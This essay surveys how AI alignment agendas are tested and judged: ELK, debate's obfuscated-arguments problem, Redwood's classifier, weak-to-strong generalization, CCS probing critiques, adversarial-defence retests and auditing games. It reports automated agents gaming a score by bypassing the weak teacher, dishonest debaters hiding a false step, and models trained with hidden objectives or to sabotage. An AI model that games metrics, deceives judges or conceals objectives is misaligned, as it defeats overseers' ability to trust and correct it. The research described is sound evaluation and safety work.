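Several entrants noticed that the human simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos look the same, even if the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, while the direct translator would give different answers. They therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. ARC replied that a bad reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories a human would find consistent with the video. Its answers would vary a lot without being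 more honest. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received honourable mentions.

An obvious complaint about the contest is that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote the counterexamples, decided which proposals they defeated, and awarded the money at its own discretion. The rulings were sometimes close. Some proposals penalised a reporter for drawing on too many parts of the predictor. The counterexample to them was technically different from one in the ELK report but had the same structure, and ARC found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether these proposals deserved a prize. In other cases, the size of the award depended on whether ARC thought a counterexample required an extra pessimistic assumption about the world. ARC acknowledged making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

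The complaint is fair, but ARC's incentives were unusual. It wanted someone to find a strategy it could not break, and was offering to pay for one. ARC also published the main families of proposals next to the counterexamples, so anyone could challenge a counterexample they thought was bad. The more serious risk was that ARC would reject a good idea because it did not fit the game, or that its breakers would all overlook the same thing.

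In the contest rules, ARC had suspected that better training data would not be enough, and that a solution would have to depend on what happens inside the model. Another group later confirmed part of this reasoning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy is certain to produce an honest AI system if the feedback depends only on the system's behaviour, even if all the feedback is correct. In one example, an AI answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can reward it for stating the recorded temperature correctly, but if nobody measured the sunshine, they cannot directly reward the right answer about sunshine. An AI that gives its best guess and an AI that gives whatever the evaluators would accept can both do perfectly in training.

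The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't establish how often training would go wrong, so behavioural training might still be worth using for a developer who only needs good odds.

### From the vault to random networks

ELK remains open, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works mostly on a more basic problem. Its first follow-up, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault from cases where it predicts tampering. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent overview, lists this kind of detection as an optional ingredient.

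The main goal since 2025 has been to predict a neural network's average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs would. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this would help. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. A catastrophe then has a probability of one in 10^18, and finding one by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs and multiply them.

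ARC's central hypothesis is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would let an algorithm match the accuracy of sampling in the same computing time. This is far more precise than the target for 2022. ARC also found that its first version of the hypothesis allowed the explanation to simply contain the answer, and fixed this by requiring the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

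The new criterion still has weaknesses. The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of the word and relies on its researchers' strong opinions about what qualifies. The hypothesis is also hard to refute because it requires only that a suitable explanation and algorithm exist, so if ARC's researchers fail to find them, the reason may be that they need more time.

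Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls the agenda a specific and falsifiable bet, and puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the agenda fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. These forecasts are candid, but the essay describes success in much more detail than failure, and predicting when ARC will notice a failure doesn't specify what would count as one.

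*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains why one former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has become sceptical. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a later post in the series, the same researcher notes that it is always a little fuzzy what counts as explaining a model's behaviour well enough. ARC chose two practical tasks for its explanations partly to make this concrete. It has also launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd, inviting people to improve on its estimates for small random networks. Unlike the ELK contest, this one has an objective standard for comparing entries, since anyone with enough computing power can find a network's average output by running it.

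### Arguments with a hidden mistake

Debate's proposers looked for flaws by having people play the AI debaters. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed the method in 2018. Beth Barnes and Christiano, with colleagues at OpenAI, then organised debates about questions such as physics problems and looked for ways a dishonest debater could win. When they found one, they changed the rules and tried again. For instance, dishonest debaters could keep a claim vague and change its meaning under pressure, so the team added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later arguments.

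Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (December 2020) that they did not know how to stop a winning strategy for dishonest debaters. The dishonest debater defends a false conclusion by breaking it into many smaller claims. At least one must be false, but neither debater knows which.

Suppose there are 100 smaller claims, exactly one is false, and the honest debater may challenge only one. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but has only a 1% chance of picking the false claim. If the dishonest debater then splits the challenged claim into 100 parts, the chance of reaching the mistake falls to 1 in 10,000. The judge sees the challenged claims hold up and accepts the conclusion.

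Arguments like this can be easy to make. Computers can quickly tell that a very large number is not prime, but they may be unable to find its factors. A dishonest debater could say that the number has no factors and split this into a million smaller claims, each that there are no factors in a particular range. Nearly all of these claims are true, and finding a false one is as hard as factoring the number.

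The honest debater could truthfully say that one of the claims must be wrong but that it is impossible to tell which. If judges accepted this reply, a dishonest debater could use it against any long, honest argument. Judges would need a way to tell the two situations apart, and Barnes and Christiano did not have one.

The flaw was potentially fatal, because debate is meant above all to make telling the truth the winning strategy for equally capable debaters. An ordinary accuracy experiment could easily have missed it. If the questions are simple enough, or the dishonest debaters are not trying very hard, nobody will build a long argument with a hidden mistake, and the average result may look good.

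Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a repair more than four years later, in June 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks the main claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until the judge can settle it directly.

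The estimator does not have to find the mistake. In a simplified version of the 100-claim example, it could give every claim a 99% chance of being true. Disputing an estimate works like a bet at those odds. If the prover bets that a claim is true, it gains one point 99 times out of 100 and loses 99 points the other time, so it gains nothing on average. A prover that does not know where the mistake is cannot beat these estimates. If the claims are independent, the probability that all 100 are true is only about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion.

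The same thing can happen to an honest argument. Suppose all 100 claims are true, but the estimator still gives each one a 99% probability. Every estimate is almost right, yet the conclusion again comes out at 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have to assume that honest provers can find stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change much when the estimates are slightly off. An argument with several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long chain in which every step has to hold often is not.

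With that assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than its opponent. The guarantee also depends on the judge getting the smallest claims right and on training producing AIs that play the game well. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, so anyone who relies on debate in a safety case would have to defend the assumption.

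This is roughly what Lakatos thought scientists should do with a refutation. The proposers kept the central idea and changed the rules, which let them explain away the refutation but also produced a new theorem. They also gave critics something specific to look for, namely a true claim that matters for safety and has no stable argument.

### A classifier that was supposed never to miss

In a project that began in 2021, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, set itself a very strict target. It wanted a language model to continue short stories without ever describing an injury, as far as the researchers could tell, and without writing noticeably worse. The team trained a classifier to reject continuations in which someone got hurt. Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team retrained it on what they found, a method called adversarial training. Injuries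 in fiction are harmless, but the team wanted practice at preventing a failure that must not happen even once.

Because the target is "never", one clear injury is enough to miss it, but no number of harmless stories can prove it has been met. Even to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, researchers would need to check about three million random continuations without finding an injury.

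Daniel Ziegler and colleagues published the results in 2022, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. Adversarial training raised the average time contractors took to find a continuation that fooled the classifier from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 when they had a software tool to help them attack it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text. The project would have been a success if the criterion had been that adversarial training should make attacks harder.

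The project failed by its original target. Later that year, the team wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that they had fallen well short. The classifier still missed injuries in randomly sampled stories, and adversarial training had not made these misses less frequent. It also missed some very obvious injuries. The researchers added a note to their earlier announcement saying that its tone had been too positive.

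The team very likely would not have written this retrospective if they had aimed only for improvement. The published numbers were good enough that an outsider would have had little reason to complain. Because of their original target, the researchers had to compare their classifier with what they had wanted.

The result did not settle whether adversarial training can make AI systems reliable enough. Redwood's researchers did not think they had demonstrated a negative result, because poor choices in the training process could explain the failures. They may well have been right. To test the wider agenda, they would have had to decide beforehand how much data, which model and how many rounds of attack would be enough, and accept failure under those conditions as evidence against the method.

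### Performance gap recovered

OpenAI's researchers chose a very different kind of criterion for weak-to-strong generalization, an agenda about how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) studied a version of the problem that they could test, with a small model in place of the human. They train a larger model on the small model's labels, which are often wrong, and hope that it will do better than the small model.

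Their main measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained by weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 90% of the time if trained on correct answers. If the strong model is right 78% of the time after learning from the weak one, PGR is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 60%. A PGR of zero means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 100% means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

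Burns and colleagues' best method for GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on a set of language tasks, using a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2. This measure is convenient for a research programme because teams can use it to compare methods and track improvement. It can also be misleading when the gap is small. If the weak model scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a gain of one percentage point counts as recovering half the gap.

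High PGR is weak evidence against the flaw that worried ARC. A very capable model trained by people might learn to predict what they would say, including their mistakes, as the human simulator does. A small model's mistakes may have been hard for GPT-4 to imitate, but human mistakes may be much easier for future models, which will have learned from huge amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues pointed out this difference themselves. A method could therefore score very well in their experiments and still fail when people are the supervisors.

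In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents a weak-to-strong problem and let them propose ideas and run experiments. The agents reached a PGR of 97%, close to the maximum, while two human researchers had reached 23% after a week. The agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not used for development, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

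Some of the agents also raised the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one trained the strong model to choose the most common answer, because it was usually correct, and ignored the weak teacher. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result. An agent told to maximise a proxy will look for easy ways to do so, which makes any weakness in a proposer's criterion more harmful.

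Later results from Anthropic transferred better to other models, though they were measured differently. Anthropic tested automated researchers on ten alignment failures, including deception, and measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score they could close. For deception, the best method beat ideas from experienced human researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Together with the Claude Opus 4.8 result mentioned earlier, this suggests that some recent gains carry over to the kind of models companies release, whereas the near-perfect PGR did not.

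### Why some proposers caught their own mistakes

ARC, the debate researchers and Redwood each assigned someone to make the method fail. The breaker tried to invent a world in which the reporter would lie, the dishonest debaters tried to mislead the judge, and the contractors tried to get a description of an injury past the classifier. The Claude agents working on weak-to-strong generalization were instead trying to raise a score. They were good at it, and a high score was enough until the trial on Sonnet 4.

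The criteria also differed in how they treated a single failure. One counterexample defeated an ELK strategy, and one reliable trick for dishonest debaters was enough to make Barnes and Christiano revise the rules. PGR is an average, so a method can raise it while failing in the cases that matter. Averages are useful for choosing between methods, but a proposer who promises safety in the worst case should have to report the worst cases too.

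Redwood's experience suggests that the original goal also matters. Its results looked like a success compared with the previous classifier but fell short of that goal. A funder can therefore ask proposers what they hope to achieve before asking how they want to measure it. If they could meet their proposed criterion while achieving much less than they hope to, the funder should ask for a harder one.

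These cases may give too flattering a picture of self-testing, since nobody knows how many teams found a serious flaw and kept quiet. The proposers also had fairly little to lose. Obfuscated arguments became a well-known research problem, ARC kept working, and Redwood moved on to other projects. None of the proposers had agreed beforehand that a bad result would end their funding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute showed more candour when it admitted in 2020 that its main research push had largely failed, as did Google DeepMind when it decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method it had helped to develop. But researchers who readily publish a flaw when it makes an interesting paper might be slower to publish one if they would lose their jobs over it.

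## Letting critics set the criterion

Outside critics don't risk their own jobs by exposing a flaw in someone else's agenda. They can run a test, which the proposers can repeat, or make an argument, which the proposers can answer with another argument.

### A probe for what a model knows

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a model's knowledge in its internal activations without using the model's own answers or human labels. CCS looked like a promising start on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A method like this would be very useful for supervising a model that knows more than its trainers, because they could not label the difficult examples correctly.

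CCS starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" Researchers write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's internal activity for both versions. The two versions differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" versions from the activity for each one, and do the same for the "No" versions. They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns the activity into a probability that a version is true.

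The probe learns by minimising a loss, a number that is lower when its probabilities are better behaved:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term is small only when at least one probability is close to zero, which stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. The table gives the loss for four pairs.

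| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Burns and colleagues argued that truth is consistent in this way and that few other features inside a language model are likely to be, so a probe with a low loss should be tracking the truth.

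They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer. Those averages exclude one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and using the trained probe.

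The more important question was whether CCS would still work when a model says something false. Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, and R. Huben noted in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* that because the test had not misled five of the six models, it might not show whether CCS was robust. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested CCS on a lying model, and suggested this as a good stress test.

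### Bananas, sheds and Alice

A team at Google DeepMind was excited about CCS and tried to build a deception detector with it, but could not get it to work well enough. The team then wrote a refutation, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), which disputes the claim that few features other than truth would satisfy the CCS loss.

They first proved that every yes-or-no property of a question satisfies it perfectly. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of letters. When the number is even, the probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0, and when it is odd, the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. That is the lowest possible loss, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on the correct answer to the question.

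Their second proof starts from any probe that CCS might find. In the table, the first and last rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. You can therefore reverse the probe's answers to any set of questions without changing the loss. (The proof uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, because the original favours low probabilities.) So a low loss alone is not evidence that a probe tracks the truth.

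Farquhar and colleagues point out that the proofs establish only that such probes exist. A real probe is a simple formula that may be unable to count letters, and training might happen to favour the truth. To find out what training does favour, the team experimented on three language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. They also tested two standard statistical methods that don't use the consistency of truth: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters.

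In one experiment, a random half of a set of film reviews had the word "Banana" added and the other half had "Shed". Without the extra words, the methods were good at judging whether a review was positive. With them, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. PCA and k-means had learned to detect which word had been added, and so had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

Real datasets are unlikely to contain anything so crude, so the next experiment added an opinion. Each prompt stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The effect was weaker in one model that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the result was as clear.

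A subtler version produced weaker evidence. Alice now answered a few example questions about the topics of texts, and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not contain her answer to the final question. For texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, but PCA and k-means mostly gave the right one.

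Farquhar and colleagues also found that the wording of a prompt could matter even with no distraction. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the methods did better with the largest model if the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally. CCS gave much the same answers as PCA, so its special loss seemed to make little difference. Burns and colleagues had also found little difference, with PCA scoring 70.1% and CCS 71.2%.

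Burns could reply that even if a few other features look like truth, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list would be short, because a model predicts internet text better if it tracks what many different groups believe, and each group's beliefs are roughly consistent too. Neither side had counted these features, so this question stayed open. The original accuracy figures still stood, but the critics had refuted the explanation for them, which was the main reason to expect CCS to work on models that know more than people do.

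### What happened to the idea

Researchers kept trying to find knowledge without labels. A team from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and other institutions had started trying to improve CCS in spring 2023. They used models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained their probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their best settings scored 0.648, while a much simpler method that needed labels scored 0.63. Across all the network's layers, rewarding a probe for consistency between a statement and its negation made the results worse. The team published the results and called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

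Others tried to repair CCS directly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the problem that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. Its method sorts the question pairs into groups and normalises each group separately, which should weaken distractions like Alice's opinion.

A more successful line of work does without the probe. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that are logically consistent and that a model can easily predict from one another. For small training sets, models trained on these labels can do as well as models trained on the correct ones. The paper also includes a task designed to defeat the method, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. A model has no way to guess this preference, so the method fails.

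In early 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, a group that included researchers at Anthropic, tested a range of these methods much more severely. They reported in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that none was reliable. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution out of two to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually mattered less. They also tested the methods on statements from a fact-checking website, which were labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy.

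Canavan and colleagues also tested conditions that ordinary benchmarks leave out. A system that watches for malicious code will mostly see safe code, so they trained the methods on commands that were 99% or 100% safe. Most then became poor at ranking safe commands above malicious ones. On a mixture of maths problems and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. Such failures could easily go unnoticed in real use, because people would rely on the methods where nobody has the right answers to check against.

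The critics' kind of test has therefore become part of the research, at least for some groups. Canavan's colleague Fabien Roger had earlier complained that people were a bit too enthusiastic about the CCS results, in an early and fairly sympathetic critique called *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Despite the refutation, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still introduces CCS as a method for extracting a model's factual beliefs.

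### Defences that outsiders tested again

CCS is a single case, but computer security has a longer record of critics running tests. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model go wrong, such as an image with tiny changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Researchers have published many defences against them, usually with experiments showing that the defences work, and other researchers have retested some of them.

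*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that, of nine defences from one leading machine learning conference, six failed completely and one failed partially. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and all of them failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined twelve defences meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking language models. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

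The thirteen defences in the 2020 study are the most worrying for anyone who relies on proposers' tests. By then, the field had learned that a defence needs testing by someone who knows how it works and adapts to it. The thirteen teams tried to do this, but their evaluations still missed the defences' weaknesses. They had the right criterion but ran the test badly, perhaps because it is hard to try as hard as a stranger would to break something you have spent months building.

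These counts don't measure how often defences fail in general. The 2018 study covered the defences of one kind at one conference, but Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs partly to illustrate different strategies. Critics may also be less likely to write papers about defences that held up.

Still, the proposers could not easily dispute the results, because they had written the claims that the critics tested. The 2018 study judged each defence against the kind of attacker described in the paper proposing it, and a single working attack was enough to show that the claim was false. A funder can copy this division of labour by having the proposer write down what the method will withstand and then paying someone else to attack it. Outsiders have tested builders' claims about sparse autoencoders in the same way.

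### Planting the answer

Critics and proposers can still disagree about whether a test detected what it was meant to detect. Nobody has a list of what a language model knows, so a probe that predicts the correct answers may be detecting the model's knowledge or only its representation of what people would say. An auditing game avoids this problem because its designers choose what the test should find and train it into the model beforehand.

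Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model learned about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then learned to exploit those flaws. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three found the objective, using methods that included interpretability, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

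Because the organisers planted the answer, they can compare each team's report with a description of the objective that they wrote before the search began. A team that finds nothing cannot claim there was nothing to find, a team that finds something else cannot claim that it found the real problem, and a critic cannot dismiss a correct report by raising the standard afterwards. People may still disagree about whether the game resembles a real audit, but they can argue about that before the results come in.

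*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also describes practical limits of the game. Human auditors can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. They also vary in skill, and there are too few experts to collect a statistically meaningful number of results. AI auditors can start afresh every time. Anthropic built one and gave it the same challenge as the human teams. In one example from the paper, the auditor used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water.

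How the organisers plant a hidden behaviour in a model affects how hard it is to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation, that it does not admit to when asked. Auditors did better on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents than on those that had learned it from demonstrations, and training a model harder not to confess made the audit harder still. A proposer who chose only the easiest models could therefore get a high score for a weak method. The people who plant the behaviours should be independent of the people whose method is being tested, and should use several ways of planting them.

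A game in which every model hides something has another weakness, because an auditor who always reports a problem will never miss one. In a 2026 game, Anthropic gave a human auditor, working with an AI system, three models trained to sabotage the company and two ordinary ones. An auditor who labeled all five models saboteurs would be wrong about two. The saboteurs had no training in hiding from audits, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the auditor could catch a model that does hide.

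Passing an auditing game is evidence that auditors can find the kinds of objectives researchers know how to plant. A harmful objective that arises by accident in ordinary training might look different inside the network or leave no trace in the training data. Failing is stronger evidence, because auditors who can't find a planted objective are unlikely to find an accidental one.

### Critics who argue

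Some criticisms of alignment agendas do not include a test. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published one of the best known in 2022, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. Soares expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend far beyond what it trained on, but its good behaviour will not. He reviewed several researchers' plans, including work on ELK and interpretability, and argued that most did not address this, so a plan could succeed completely on its own terms and still leave the most dangerous problem unsolved.

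The best reply is that the criticism depends on a forecast. If AI abilities grow gradually, researchers can test each generation of systems and use it to help oversee the next, and a method that works only for a while is still valuable. The proposers could also say they never promised to solve the whole problem alone. Neither reply helps much if Soares is right that abilities will jump suddenly. But his essay doesn't name a result that proposers could produce in the next few years to show their plan had passed, so it can't serve as a failure criterion as it stands.

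It becomes more useful if a reviewer asks every proposer what would happen to their method if abilities jumped suddenly. Dung and Mai did almost exactly this in their analysis of seven techniques. They also relied on argument, but they at least applied the same question to every technique.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a more specific case in 2023, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that people had given hardly any convincing reasons to think interpretability would reduce the risks from AI. He thought using it to detect deception was out of reach, and that people could often achieve the same goals more easily without looking inside the model. He also thought too many junior researchers were going into the field.

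An obvious answer is that interpretability was young and could help without being enough alone. Supporters can now also cite the auditing game, in which some of the successful teams used interpretability. But those teams also had the training data, so the game does not show whether they needed interpretability, and Segerie's point about easier methods still stands.

It is hard to find a project that stopped because of either essay. The Alignment Research Center moved from ELK to predicting the behaviour of neural networks, but it did so by following up its own ideas. Interpretability research continued after Segerie's essay. When Google DeepMind's team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025, it cited its own experiments, in which simpler methods had done better. Those experiments were very close to the comparison that Segerie's argument required, but the team changed its plans only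 after running them. The essays may have influenced students choosing what to work on, or researchers who never wrote down their reasons, but that influence would be hard to detect.

### How a critic's criterion goes wrong

A critic who wants an agenda to fail may set a criterion that no agenda, even a sound one, could meet, such as proof, before anyone has built a superintelligence, that a method will control it.

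A funder can check whether a critic's test is impossible to pass by including a method that ought to pass it, just as they can check a proposer's test by including something deliberately broken. Farquhar and colleagues included an ordinary probe trained on the correct answers, and it worked well in all their experiments. This showed that the information was there to find, even with Alice's opinion in the prompt, so an impossible task does not explain why CCS failed.

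Sometimes nobody has an example known to be sound. Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, faces this problem in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), where he proposes testing the process that produces a model. He suggests running a training process in many simulated worlds, each with its own training data and a small program that decides whether the result was a failure. If a process fails in 1% of such worlds, testing it in about 300 randomly chosen ones gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The calculation covers only worlds like those in the sample, so the real world has to be a plausible member of the set. Kalai warns that the simulators could be too strict or too simple. He also mentions comparing each world with and without the AI, which gives a rough check on strictness. If a simulated world ends in disaster even without the AI, its failure criterion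 is useless for judging the AI.

Critics can also test a claim that the proposer never made. Burns and colleagues described ELK as a worst-case problem and said they were working on an empirical version with current models. It would have been unfair to call CCS a failure just because someone could imagine a model that defeated it. Farquhar and colleagues instead attacked the published claim that few features besides truth would be consistent. This kind of unfairness is usually easy to spot because the critic cannot quote the claim. But the relevant claim is not always in the paper. A proposer who writes modestly for a journal and promises much more in a grant application should have to defend what the application promised.

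A critic with a rival agenda is harder to judge, because rivals often know the most and may well be right. One warning sign is that the critic doesn't apply the same standard to their own work. Soares does fairly well here, since his institute admitted its own failure in 2020. Another is that the critic adds a new condition after the agenda passes a test. The easiest way to guard against that is to ask the critic before the test what result would change their mind. The Google DeepMind team behind the CCS refutation gave several answers, including evidence that a model stores its own knowledge differently from its representation of what others believe. A critic who can't name any such result may still find real flaws, but should not decide whether the agenda has failed.

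## Letting a funder's panel set the criterion

A funder that trusts neither the proposer nor the critics to write the criterion can choose its own reviewers. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, did this in 2016 when deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It also asked MIRI to predict the reviews before anyone wrote them. Both sides later published much of the exchange, so readers can check the review as well as the research.

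### Five results and twelve reviewers

The panel was judging Agent Foundations, which had been MIRI's main research agenda since 2013. Open Philanthropy found the work especially hard to evaluate because it often didn't fit into any academic subfield, so few people had the right background to judge it. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For instance, someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi should think it equally likely to be a 5 or a 3. The fifth was about how a computer system could reliably reason about systems like itself.

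Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that existed as papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed these papers. MIRI wanted to keep the fifth result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their views.

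Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant MIRI's agenda was to reducing the risk from AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the neural network approach behind today's systems. The reviewers mostly found the papers nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

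Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. It made a grant at all partly because the panel might be wrong and few other funders would support such unusual work. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support in two or three years without a stronger case for the research. This warning was close to a kill criterion, but Open Philanthropy didn't specify what would make the case stronger.

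The advisers were not entirely neutral. MIRI (2016) said when announcing the grant that all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a different research programme, and that Open Philanthropy was interested in funding work related to it. Since the panel compared MIRI's agenda with other research the funder might support, the advisers were partly comparing it with their own. But Christiano had collaborated with MIRI and tended to be the most optimistic about its work. The outside academics helped judge MIRI's progress but not the agenda's relevance to AI risk.

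### What MIRI predicted

Before sending out the papers, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, told MIRI what he planned to ask the reviewers. Outsiders would assess the papers' arguments and the novelty, difficulty and significance of their results. The advisers would judge how much progress the papers made on MIRI's own agenda, and how useful more work like this would be in addressing AI risk. Beckstead asked MIRI how likely each group was to rate each paper "good", "bad" or "meh", and which ratings a funder should find informative.

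In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) published the predictions he had sent. The table gives the probability he assigned to a rating of "good".

| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisers, on progress | Advisers, on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | a bit under 45% | about 20% |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | about 45% | about 20% |
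| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 10% | 50% | 15% |

Soares warned that he had not thought too hard about these numbers. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time to talk much more with its researchers.

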